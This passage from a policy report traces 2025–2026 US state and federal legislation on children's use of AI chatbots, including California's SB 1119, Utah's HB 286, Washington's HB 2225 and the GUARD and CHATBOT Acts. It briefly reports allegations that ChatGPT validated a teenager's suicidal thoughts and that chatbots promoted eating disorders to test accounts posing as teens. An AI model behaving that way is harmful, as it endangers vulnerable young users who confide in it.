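The legislature took up two nearly identical bills, SB 1119 by Steve Padilla in the Senate and AB 2023 by Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in the Assembly. Several committees approved them in the same week of April, according to *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2026). Maria Raine, Adam's mother, testified that month.

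Both bills built on the initiative's framework, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) acknowledges, but the June text adopted many of the critics' demands. It counted severe psychological harm as well as physical injury, and it let harmed children and their parents sue and claim punitive damages. SB 1119 required a message to parents within 12 hours if there was a substantial risk that a child would suffer severe harm, whereas the initiative had required a "timely" message if a child "will" suffer it. The critics lost on two points. The audits would stay confidential, and the bill kept SB 243's exemptions for certain video game characters and smart speakers.

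Industry groups objected to almost all of it. TechNet complained that legislators were bringing back outside audits, which they had removed from SB 243 only a year earlier. It also warned that a two-hour daily limit made little sense for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. OpenAI was not on the lists of supporters and opponents that the committee published in July.

OpenAI declared its support shortly before the final vote. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* relays a Politico report that legislators had amended the bill on Friday 28 August, and that one change narrowed when families could sue. Politico also reported that Altman had tried to speak to Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had talked, and nobody has shown that Altman was involved in the amendment. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, a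 version with extra safeguards and parental controls, so it had already built some of what the bill would require. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI praised the bill for recognising that "AI is not social media" and for preserving responsible uses of memory. The bill's June text would have made chatbots forget a child's conversations by default.

The Assembly passed SB 1119 on 31 August (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). The Senate had passed an earlier version 39–0. AB 2023 had passed the Assembly 66–8 in May, but the last step listed in LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) is a Senate committee vote on 13 August, so SB 1119 seems to have become the bill carrying both proposals.

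Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 as "Adam's Law". Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) lists risk assessments, independent audits, crisis protocols and parental controls among the law's requirements. Unless parents change the limits, a child can use a chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day. Operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm and may be liable if they fail to act, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026).

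Part of Steyer's abandoned first initiative became law the same day, when Newsom also signed a bill that lets injured children recover damages from large social media platforms. It uses the formula Steyer had proposed in October: $5,000 per violation up to $1 million per child, or three times the actual damages. Steyer had wanted the formula to apply to AI companies too, but the new law covers only social media.

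### A quarrel inside the present-harms camp

The groups that fought over the initiative all wanted strict rules on chatbots for children. At least three signers of the February letter, Tech Oversight California, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Children's Advocacy Institute, had backed AB 1064 alongside Common Sense Media a few months earlier. They disagreed with Common Sense Media about whether families should be able to enforce the new rules, whether a defendant should help write them, and whether one organisation could negotiate for the rest. Nobody argued that protecting children was more or less important than preventing catastrophe.

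Common Sense Media had abandoned SB 243 as too weak in September 2025, but by January it was itself defending a compromise. That suggests the groups disagreed more about tactics than about basic beliefs, and the dispute eased fairly quickly. By July, Common Sense Media and four of the eight groups behind the letter were supporting SB 1119. A fifth, the Children's Advocacy Institute, offered support if legislators brought the bill closer to a New York bill based on AB 1064. In its letter supporting SB 1119, Children Now still complained of the initiative's "numerous loopholes."

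The catastrophic-risk camp had little part in this, and no group concerned mainly with catastrophe was on the July list. Encode, which works in both camps, supported SB 1119 and asked for a stronger version.

### The four tests

The main ideas, including outside audits, predated the Raine lawsuit. What came afterwards was OpenAI's willingness to support a law.

The text changed repeatedly between October 2025 and August 2026, mostly because of bargaining over liability and cost, and it never gained a provision on frontier AI. One clause traces back to the lawsuit brought by Adam Raine's parents. A week after they sued, OpenAI announced that it would notify parents when ChatGPT detected a teenager in acute distress. The initiative turned that promise into a duty, and SB 1119 tightened it.

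The backers named the law after him. The Assembly committee's analysis also quotes his last exchange with ChatGPT and lists other suicides and several attacks on other people, including the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which eight people died. Legislators used that list to support a bill about children and companion chatbots, although they could have treated it as evidence about powerful general-purpose models.

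The most important new supporter was OpenAI, which had opposed AB 1064 but asked Newsom to sign SB 1119, a bill named after a boy whose parents were suing the company. This change of position separated OpenAI from the trade groups, which were still asking for amendments in July.

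## Utah's joint bill and other state laws outside California

California's legislators dealt with chatbots and catastrophic risks in separate bills. In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and a former Google employee, covered both in one bill, HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. The bill tested whether a publicized death could help pass a frontier safety rule.

### One bill for two kinds of risk

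Much of HB 286 followed SB 53. It used the same thresholds (10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue) and nearly the same definition of a catastrophe. Large developers would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments before releasing a model.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would also have introduced a requirement that large developers have a child protection plan for any chatbot of their own that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. The plan would have had to address the risk that the chatbot would treat a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress if a human did it. If a chatbot did treat a minor this way, the company would have had 15 days to tell the state.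 A single child's suicide could therefore have triggered a report, which SB 53 does not require.

Utah's bill combined child safety with frontier AI regulation, with the odd result that a company's duty to plan for children's safety depended partly on how much computation it had used. The bill would have covered OpenAI but almost certainly not Character.AI, a much smaller company. It would not have limited how much computation anyone could use. Families would have gained no new right to sue, since only the attorney general could seek penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

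The bill's early backers had also supported SB 53. The launch announcement, Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, quotes the Secure AI Project and Encode, which both co-sponsored the California law. Encode had told the stories of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer to promote a chatbot bill in California, and in Utah it could use them for a frontier bill as well.

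Fiefia did so from the start. He opened the committee hearing on 27 January with Adam's death, which he blamed on OpenAI rushing out a model to keep up with a competitor (Cabrera, 2026, *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*). Adam's father had made the same complaint to the US Senate without proposing a law on testing. HB 286 came closer to being such a law, but it might not have slowed the release, because each company would have written its own plan and the bill set no minimum testing period. Fiefia had already removed mandatory outside audits and state safety standards from the bill.

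The committee approved the bill 8–0.

### The White House memo

On 12 February the White House sent Utah's leaders a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and calling it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo gave no reasons. A source told Axios that officials had also spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill without proposing any changes (*Scoop*, 2026).

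The House had already suspended debate on the bill on 5 February, a week before the memo, according to the legislative tracker PRIA, although Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) says the memo came first. The private pressure may have begun by 5 February. On 3 March the House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee, where it died without a floor vote.

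The child-safety exception in Trump's executive order applied only to proposals for Congress, so the memo did not break the order's terms. But it was hard to reconcile with the public assurances of David Sacks, the president's AI adviser. Sacks had said the administration was "not pushing back on" state laws on "kid safety", according to the newsletter Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. A conservative opinion article in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of reneging on a compromise with its own voters. It was one of the few documents from these fights to put two arguments plainly side by side, citing the deaths of Sewell and Adam and then, in the next paragraph, the danger of a superintelligence beyond human control.

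Nine parents whose children had died or suffered harm also protested in a letter to the governor and legislative leaders. They belonged to ParentsRISE!, a group that campaigns for online safety, and called HB 286 "the bare minimum". One of them, Jennie DeSerio, grew up in Utah and blames TikTok's recommendations for her son Mason's suicide in 2022. Like some of the families who fought the moratorium, she campaigned against social media before turning to AI.

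### Whether the combination helped

Combining child safety and catastrophic risk in one bill brought in supporters whom a bill only on biological weapons and loss of control would probably not have attracted. Bereaved parents and Utah's child-safety activists defended HB 286 alongside groups that worry about catastrophe. The launch announcement reported that 90 percent of Utah voters supported the bill, but the question asked about protocols to manage critical risks *and* protect children, so the result doesn't measure support for either part alone.

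Opponents objected to combining the two subjects in one bill. Andrew Wood of TechNet, the trade group that also fought California's bills, told the committee that HB 286 "improperly conflates" child safety, which depends on the finished product, with technical requirements for frontier models. The objection has some merit, since a company can change how a chatbot talks to a teenager without changing the underlying model. But HB 286 kept the two plans separate and gave each its own definitions, so Wood's claim that the combination made several provisions unworkable seems exaggerated.

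The objections that mattered came from Republican leaders. House Speaker Mike Schultz said the bill "went well beyond protecting kids", according to Deseret News' *Trump White House pressures Utah lawmakers to back off AI transparency law* (2026). He had earlier told reporters that he understood the administration's concern about states making rules that touched national security. Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore complained that the bill regulated a widely applicable technology, whereas Utah's earlier laws had dealt with particular uses. Both men had a motive to find a principled reason for a retreat that the White House wanted. Still, they chose to object to the frontier half, and the bill's supporters had made that easy by presenting it as a child-safety measure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had helped to organise the campaign against the moratorium, headlined its protest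 *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*. Because the text also mentioned radiological weapons, a legislator could fairly say that the bill was about more than child safety.

For comparison, Fiefia's second bill that session, HB 438, dealt only with companion chatbots. It would have required reminders and breaks for minors, crisis referrals for users who mentioned suicide, and limits on advertising to children. Schultz promised to move it forward even as he shelved HB 286 (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). The House passed it 68–1. With Cullimore as its floor sponsor, it then failed in the Senate on 5 March by 12 votes to 15, according to the Better Utah Institute.

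A child-safety bill with no frontier provisions thus got much further and still didn't become law. The White House sometimes opposed chatbot bills too. It lobbied Florida legislators against Governor Ron DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights", which included protections for children who use companion chatbots. Combining the two parts of Utah's bill probably hurt the child protection plan more than the frontier rules. The administration would probably have opposed a copy of SB 53 in any case, while the child protection plan on its own would have had the speaker's sympathy and a better claim to the administration's promise.

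Governor Spencer Cox's position fits this reading. A week after the memo, he argued in Washington that states should lead on AI policy (KUER, *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026). After the session, he said that he broadly agreed with the federal government and that "some bills even here" had tried to stifle innovation. The bill he regretted losing was HB 438 (PBS Utah, *What's Next for Bills That Didn't Pass the Legislature*, 2026). By September he was asking Congress for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports (Gehrke, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, 2026). HB 286 had contained both, so Cox seems to have objected less to the rules than to a state imposing them.

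Fiefia suffered no visible penalty for defying the White House. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Nobody has shown that AI decided the race. He has said he will keep refining HB 286 with industry and others.

### The chatbot bills of 2026

Chatbot bills were by then common across the country. Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, counted nearly 100 introduced in the states that year. Its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) later listed about 126 bills in 37 states.

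Far fewer bills passed than were introduced, and the available totals mix chatbots with other subjects. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care between the start of 2025 and June 2026. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) reports that more than half of the states that considered such bills had enacted at least one. Some of those laws must concern only health care, so the number of states with a chatbot law is probably lower. Tulfo and Liu say lawsuits over children's deaths helped prompt the legislation.

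New York acted before most of these states. Its legislature passed a companion-chatbot law with the state budget in May 2025, after Megan Garcia's lawsuit but before the Raines', and the law took effect that November. California's SB 243 followed and became the usual model. The table compares these two laws with Washington's 2026 law and Utah's failed chatbot bill.

| | New York (2025) | California SB 243 (2025) | Washington HB 2225 (2026) | Utah HB 438 (failed) |
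|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | At the start and every three hours | If a user could be misled; every three hours for known minors | At the start and every three hours; hourly for minors | Every three hours for minors |
| Suicide and self-harm | Protocol with crisis referral | Protocol to prevent suicidal content, with referral | Detection and prevention protocol | Ban on encouragement, with referral |
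| Sexual or romantic content for minors | No rule | Limits on explicit content | Limits on explicit content and simulated romance | Ban on content harmful to minors |
| Who can enforce it | Attorney general | Injured users | Attorney general and injured users | State consumer protection division |

The main disagreements are over who may sue and how far a company must go to find out a user's age. Other bills add parental controls, limits on the use of children's data, or bans on techniques that keep people talking. Michigan's SB 760, which had passed one chamber, combined age checks with restrictions on emotionally humanlike chatbots and allowed private suits.

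None of the categories the Future of Privacy Forum uses to sort these bills concerns the amount of computation in a model. The proposal that came closest to restricting model building was Tennessee's SB 1493, which would have made it a felony to train an AI model to provide emotional support. Model Republic mentions it as an extreme case unlikely to pass. Under the bill, a company could still have trained a model of any size for other purposes.

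### How Washington passed HB 2225

News reports prompted Washington's law. Governor Bob Ferguson, a Democrat, requested the bill and made it one of his 2026 priorities. His policy adviser told legislators that Ferguson had read the coverage of teenage suicides and chatbots and often mentioned his own children, according to OPB's *Washington state lawmakers look to protect minors from AI chatbots* (2026). Lisa Wellman, who sponsored the Senate version, also gave the lawsuits and news stories as her reason.

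The parents' testimony to the US Senate on 16 September had reached Washington's state government even earlier. An October 2025 presentation by the state's technology agency, WaTech (2025), cited the hearing and Common Sense Media's tests, including the finding that chatbots had promoted eating disorders to test accounts posing as teenagers. The hearing was therefore contributing to a state bill within weeks, though it had produced no federal law in that time.

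HB 2225 covers chatbots that maintain a humanlike relationship over several conversations. It excludes general virtual assistants, some business and gaming bots, and narrow educational tools, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). ChatGPT may be hard to classify, because many people use it as an assistant and some, like Adam Raine, come to use it as a confidant. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected to this sort of vagueness in *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) and wanted requirements tied to concrete, testable product features.

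Most of the opposition concerned private lawsuits, and some critics wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law. According to Government Technology, Wellman replied that parents needed a way to act when a case was too small for the attorney general's office to take up. The final law lets individuals sue by treating a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act.

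That right may be of limited use to a bereaved family. California's SB 243 offers at least $1,000 per violation, but Washington's law sets no fixed sum, so a plaintiff must prove actual damages, which a court can increase (Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026). Washington's courts have also long limited damages under the Consumer Protection Act to harm to business or property. Parents suing over a death would probably still have to rely on negligence or product liability, as families elsewhere already do.

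The House approved the bill 69–28 in February, the Senate passed it 43–5 in March, and the House then accepted the Senate's changes 74–21. Ferguson signed it on 24 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lisa Callan, its House sponsor, told Tulfo and Liu that "lives are being lost" and that Washington State couldn't wait for Congress. She also feared that a weaker federal law would override the state's.

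### Google and the exemptions

By March 2026 some technology companies had moved from opposing chatbot bills outright to supporting milder ones. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but with changes that favoured companies.

Five of the six bills exempted chatbots housed inside another service. This could exempt some of Google's and Meta's most widely used products, such as Meta AI inside Instagram. The bills also restricted lawsuits, in some cases leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone. And they narrowed the conditions under which a company had to treat a user as a child. Arizona's extra protections, for example, covered only minors with accounts, so they would not have applied to a 14-year-old using a chatbot without logging in.

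Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the wording at a Hawaii hearing. The company did not respond when Transformer asked about the exemptions and its part in shaping the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google as a member, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with legislators. The Chamber of Progress itself objected to the age provisions, which it thought could push companies in Hawaii into verifying ages or collecting too much user data. Bagchi said there was no way to verify that someone is a minor without invading their privacy.

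Google evidently made similar requests to several states. Transformer reasonably inferred some coordination from the matching text, but the bills could also be similar because legislators copied Oregon and heard from the same lobbyist. It is unclear who first wrote the exemptions.

Google supports some content and design rules for chatbots. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, it asks for a federal law that would require disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient and a protocol for questions about self-harm, and would ban gamified rewards. California's legislators had removed a similar rule on rewards from SB 243. The fight in these six states was mostly about which products the rules would cover and who could enforce them. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, which wanted a stronger bill in Hawaii, worried that legislators would pass the milder version and "feel like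 they did their job". Political scientists would predict this narrowing of the agenda, though here it threatened stricter chatbot rules as well as frontier ones.

### New York's RAISE Act and the missing limit on compute

New York's RAISE Act is the most prominent frontier safety law from this period outside California. Legislators passed it in June 2025, before the Raines sued. That version would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the closest the bill came to restricting what companies may build or sell. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and signed it that December. The signed version requires developers to report serious incidents and disclose how they assess and reduce severe risks, but it no longer includes the ban on release.

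Those negotiations weakened the act even though they took place in the months after the Raine lawsuit and the Senate hearing, when chatbot deaths were constantly in the news. Sacks praised Hochul for moving toward California's standard, but two months later his colleagues told Utah that a Republican's bill based on the same standard could not be fixed.

Like SB 53, the RAISE Act doesn't cap computing power, and neither do the chatbot laws of New York, California and Washington.

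### The four tests

Utah's and Washington's bills both came after the Raine lawsuit. Washington's sponsors attributed theirs to the reported suicides, though they also had California's SB 243 to copy. The frontier provisions in Utah's bill came from California's SB 53. The chatbot deaths plausibly led Utah to add the child protection plan and to address frontier risks and harms to children in one bill.

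Utah's HB 286 lost its audit requirements before its first hearing and changed little after that, because the White House refused to discuss amendments. Washington's legislators kept the provision allowing private lawsuits in HB 2225 despite lobbying against it. They never added a frontier AI provision to the bill.

The bills' backers cited the incidents in both states. Fiefia used Adam Raine's death to make an argument about competition between AI laboratories, which SB 53's supporters had not tried. That argument won him a unanimous committee vote and gave parents a reason to defend a bill that was largely about catastrophe, but it did not persuade the leaders who controlled the House calendar.

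In Utah, parents who had lost children joined groups concerned with catastrophic risk and stayed with them after the White House intervened. The Republican leaders instead backed only the chatbot bill. Washington State's coalition never faced that choice because nobody there had tied the chatbot bill to anything else.

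## Child-safety bills in Congress and the bargaining over state powers, 2026

While states were writing chatbot laws, members of Congress were drafting their own. Some wanted only national rules to protect children. The White House, which had failed twice in 2025 to get Congress to override state AI laws, began to treat those rules as something it could offer in exchange for an override.

### The GUARD Act

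Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, six weeks after the Senate hearing at which Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified. The Senate Judiciary Committee later approved a version that differs a good deal from the original bill, and Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2026) reproduces both.

The original bill applied to nearly every chatbot. Each user would have needed an account, and companies would have had to freeze existing accounts until their owners proved their age with a government ID or another reliable method, not just by typing in a birth date. Companies would also have had to bar anyone under 18 from AI companions, which the bill defined loosely as human-like chatbots designed to encourage or facilitate emotional interaction. The bill would have created two crimes, each with a fine of up to $100,000. One covered chatbots that might draw minors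 into sexual conduct, and the other covered chatbots that encourage suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. A company would have been guilty of either crime only if it knew of the danger or recklessly ignored it.

Hawley's replacement text, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), requires accounts and age checks only for AI companions. A chatbot now counts as a companion only if it simulates a lasting relationship or emotional interaction and also meets one of two tests. The first is that it shows attachment or takes part in exchanges where the user discloses emotions. The second is that it keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. Character.AI's chatbots plainly fit this definition, but ChatGPT is harder to classify. Medill News Service reported that the bill treats ChatGPT as an ordinary chatbot, but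 a court might disagree, because Adam Raine told ChatGPT about his feelings for months.

The replacement raised the maximum fines to $250,000 but narrowed the crimes. A chatbot would have to solicit, induce or coerce a minor toward suicide, self-injury or violence, whereas the original also covered encouragement and protected adults as well as minors. The Raines allege that ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, which would probably have been easier to prosecute under the original wording.

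The new text also moved the bill further from frontier regulation. The original crimes applied to anyone who designed or developed a dangerous chatbot, while the new ones apply only to those who offer one to the public. The US attorney general may write regulations, but none that "address the development, deployment, or general operation of artificial intelligence systems" beyond the act's own duties. A later administration therefore could not use the GUARD Act as a basis for rules on catastrophic risk.

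The Senate Judiciary Committee approved this version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026, according to its *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026). *NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act* (2026) reports that Garcia, Matthew and Maria Raine, and Mandi Furniss, whose teenager survived, attended. In it, the National Parents Union also mentions a letter of support from 33 attorneys general, but credits parents for the vote because they "refused to shut up and go away". More than 400 parents had written to the committee, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026). Hawley spoke about Sewell Setzer's death during the meeting, K-12 Dive reported.

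Some senators who supported the bill had reservations about it. Medill News Service reported that Ted Cruz called for revisions to the ban immediately after voting for it, and praised a Texas school that teaches with AI. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, supported the bill but worried about the privacy of age checks. With bereaved parents watching, it was easier for senators with doubts to vote yes and raise them later. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* quotes Hawley on a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry", and reports a threat to force a floor vote if Majority Leader John Thune did not schedule one.

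Under the approved text, the US attorney general can seek civil penalties, while state attorneys general can only ask a court to stop a violation. The Tech Oversight Project says state officials can bring criminal cases, but the text doesn't give them that power. It also doesn't give families a right to sue, although Hawley had said at the hearing that reform should start with that right. A separate bill, the AI LEAD Act, addressed liability.

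### Parental consent instead of a ban

Two days before the committee vote, Cruz introduced the CHATBOT Act with fellow Republican John Curtis and Democrats Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff. The bill would let children use chatbots under a parent's supervision. K-12 Dive describes "family accounts" through which parents would control how children under 13 use chatbots. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Cruz adds that teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account, which would start with the most protective settings. Companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from facilitating suicidal thoughts in minors, and refer suicidal children to crisis services. They would also have to tell the parents if the child's account was linked to a family account.

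The GUARD Act would bar a 15-year-old from using a companion chatbot even if both parents approved, but would allow the teenager to use a general assistant without any age check. The CHATBOT Act would allow the same teenager to use either one once a parent agreed.

The CHATBOT Act might have done more than the GUARD Act for a family like the Raines, because an alert from a linked account would have reached parents who thought ChatGPT was a study tool. The consent requirement alone probably would not have helped, since parents readily agree to an app for homework. The GUARD Act offers stronger protection to a child using a companion app like the one Sewell Setzer used, though The Tech Oversight Project notes that Character.AI was already limiting minors' access to companions.

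### Speech, privacy and "moral panic"

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had opposed California's SB 243 on free-speech grounds, campaigned against the GUARD Act from the start. A company can't identify the minors among its users without checking the adults too, so EFF argued that the original bill would end anonymous chatbot use for everyone. Hackers have repeatedly breached age-verification firms, and some people, such as survivors of abuse, avoid any service that asks who they are. EFF also expected companies facing large fines to shut teenagers out of homework help and search tools.

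After Hawley narrowed the bill, EFF welcomed the change but kept most of its objections. The age checks still rely on a user's real identity, and millions of Americans have no current government ID or account at a major bank. A parent on military deployment would have to go through an identity check to set up an AI storyteller for a young child. EFF also feared that a customer service chatbot might count as a companion if it responds kindly to a frustrated caller. That seems unlikely for most of these chatbots, because the bill excludes those that can't discuss anything outside a narrow purpose. The concern is more serious for general assistants, whose makers would have to guess how much sympathy makes a product a companion.

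The sponsors rewrote the bill to address some of these objections. It now lets chatbot companies use age information that a phone's operating system or an app store has already collected, so a user might not have to show an ID to each company. The bill would also require companies to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it, delete it when they no longer need it, and never sell it. These limits reduce the risk of misuse, but users still wouldn't be anonymous, because some company would have to know who they are.

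Hawley answered the charge that the bill is a ban by saying that companies could still offer children chatbots suited to their age (Duball, *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*). He called the approach "very modest" and said there were times when the sponsors should perhaps have gone further. Blumenthal mostly attacked the critics' motives, warning colleagues that they would "hear a lot about the First Amendment, free enterprise, and 'trust us'". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, gave a fuller legal reply, telling Medill News Service that companies have a weaker free-speech claim for a chatbot than for a social network. This is plausible, since a social network carries what other people say and a chatbot's replies have no human author, but it doesn't rule out a challenge based on users' right to receive information.

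The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, objected mainly on behalf of parents. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that companions can help some children practise social skills, and that a ban treats a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old alike while giving their parents no say. A longer report that August, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), accepts that child suicides and shootings "establish a clear need for effective chatbot regulations", but urges legislators to avoid "moral panic" about chatbots. Its main complaint is that legislators are copying rules that already work badly for social media, such as age checks for every user.

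ITIF's alternative is a flag that parents could set once on a child's device, which apps with age-restricted content would have to respect. Parents would not need to know which apps were risky, and adults would not have to prove their age. But every app would treat a child as an adult if the parents never set the flag, and children with inattentive parents may need protection most.

The two organisations differed over the CHATBOT Act. Ambrose called it flawed but liked its parental controls, including time limits and the option to turn off rewards and notifications. EFF had faulted the GUARD Act for leaving parents no choice, but it opposed the CHATBOT Act too. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) calls it a "one-size-fits-all mandate". EFF's positions on the two bills are consistent, since a law that requires parents to supervise also takes a decision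 away from them. Rejecting both bills leaves Congress with privacy laws and cases against particular companies, which is roughly what EFF recommends.

### The KIDS Act and the duty of care

House leaders worked on a broader package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which covers online games, messaging services and AI chatbots as well as social media. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it in March 2026 with no Democratic votes, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 22 June the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, announced a deal with Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* reports that the House passed the package a week later by 267 votes to 117. House leaders had used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, a threshold the bill cleared by 11 votes.

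The package contains the House's own version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The Senate's version, by Marsha Blackburn and Blumenthal, would give platforms a duty of care to prevent harms to minors, including eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. The House version would instead require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address a shorter list of harms. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) lists these as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and abuse, drugs, gambling and deceptive financial practices.

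If a platform kept recommending extreme dieting videos to a 14-year-old girl, the Senate bill would require the company to take reasonable steps to reduce the harm from its recommendations, and regulators could examine whether it had. The House bill would impose no such duty because its list of harms doesn't include eating disorders. Leaked research on Instagram and girls' body image helped launch KOSA, so the House version omits one of the harms that started the campaign.

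Critics of the duty of care think platforms would respond by removing lawful speech. A company can't know in advance whether a post about depression will comfort a reader or make things worse, so the safest course is to delete all such posts. Zach Lilly of NetChoice, an industry group, told Roll Call that the Senate bill was a "disastrous censorship regime". Lilly preferred the House bill but thought that it, too, would fail a constitutional challenge. Supporters reply that the duty concerns design features, such as endless scrolling, and not what people post. That distinction is much less clear for a recommendation system than for endless scrolling, because the system's main effect is to decide which posts a child sees.

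The chambers also disagreed about lawsuits. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who had co-sponsored the amendment against the 2025 moratorium, said the House bill would let social media companies escape cases like those they had recently lost in California and New Mexico. Pallone answered that the bill expressly lets states pass and enforce stronger laws, including ones with a duty of care. In an article reproduced in Techdirt's *kosa*, EFF's Joe Mullin argues that the House package's rules would together push services to check everyone's age, even though the KOSA section disclaims any such requirement.

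The Senate Commerce Committee approved its own version of KOSA on 5 August, with the duty of care intact. The two chambers would still have to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). That day the committee also approved, by voice vote, the CHATBOT Act and two smaller AI bills, one of which would require a study of AI toys.

None of the main bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed both chambers will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027.

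| Bill | Main provision | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | No AI companions for minors; age checks | Placed on the Senate calendar, 11 May |
| CHATBOT Act | Family accounts and parental consent | Approved by Senate committee, 5 August |
| KOSA, Senate version | Duty of care for online platforms | Approved by Senate committee, 5 August |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | No advertising to minors in chatbots; limits on chatbots' memory of them | Approved by Senate committee, 5 August |
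| KIDS Act | House package without a duty of care | Passed by the House, 29 June |

### What the White House offered

Blackburn had done more than any other Republican to defeat the 2025 moratorium, so any new attempt at preemption needed her support. On 18 March 2026 she published a draft that would create "one federal rulebook" for AI to protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities", Duball reports in *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*. For children, the draft combined KOSA's duty of care with the GUARD Act's age checks and a right to sue over defective AI products. For creators, it included the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. For conservatives, it included audits for political bias.

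Blackburn's list did not include catastrophic risk, but the draft might allow federal enforcers to demand the code, training data and weights of "advanced artificial intelligence systems", according to Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen. Leong also thought most state rules on bias and automated decisions would survive, because the draft preserved "generally applicable" state laws. It's less clear that the phrase would protect SB 53, which applies only to developers of very large models.

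The White House sent Congress its own recommendations the same month, and put protecting children first. In his December 2025 order, Trump had told the drafters not to propose overriding state child-safety laws, but he made no such exception for frontier safety laws. The offer was therefore likely to set back groups focused on catastrophic risk more than children's advocates.

By June, Blackburn and the White House were negotiating a deal in which Congress would override some state AI laws and the White House would support KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification. IAPP noted that this covered three of Blackburn's four groups and left out conservatives. It also reported that White House officials had met conservative organisations, including the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and had met separately with industry representatives, reportedly including Apple, Meta, Google and xAI.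 Blackburn's office promised that the deal would not override every state law on AI or children's safety.

Meta then dropped its opposition to KOSA. The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills, and a potential giveaway* quotes a 17 June statement by Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, which dates the change to the previous day. The group attributes it to reports that the White House would package KOSA with AI preemption and the App Store Accountability Act, both of which Meta had lobbied for. The App Store Accountability Act would make app stores, chiefly Apple's and Google's, responsible for checking ages. Fight for the Future was campaigning against KOSA and had reason to present Meta's support as cynical. Still, the timing fits, and Meta stood to gain a good deal. If the group is right, Meta was willing to accept a duty of care in exchange for fewer state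 AI laws and for age checks that other companies would carry out.

### Why the bargain stalled

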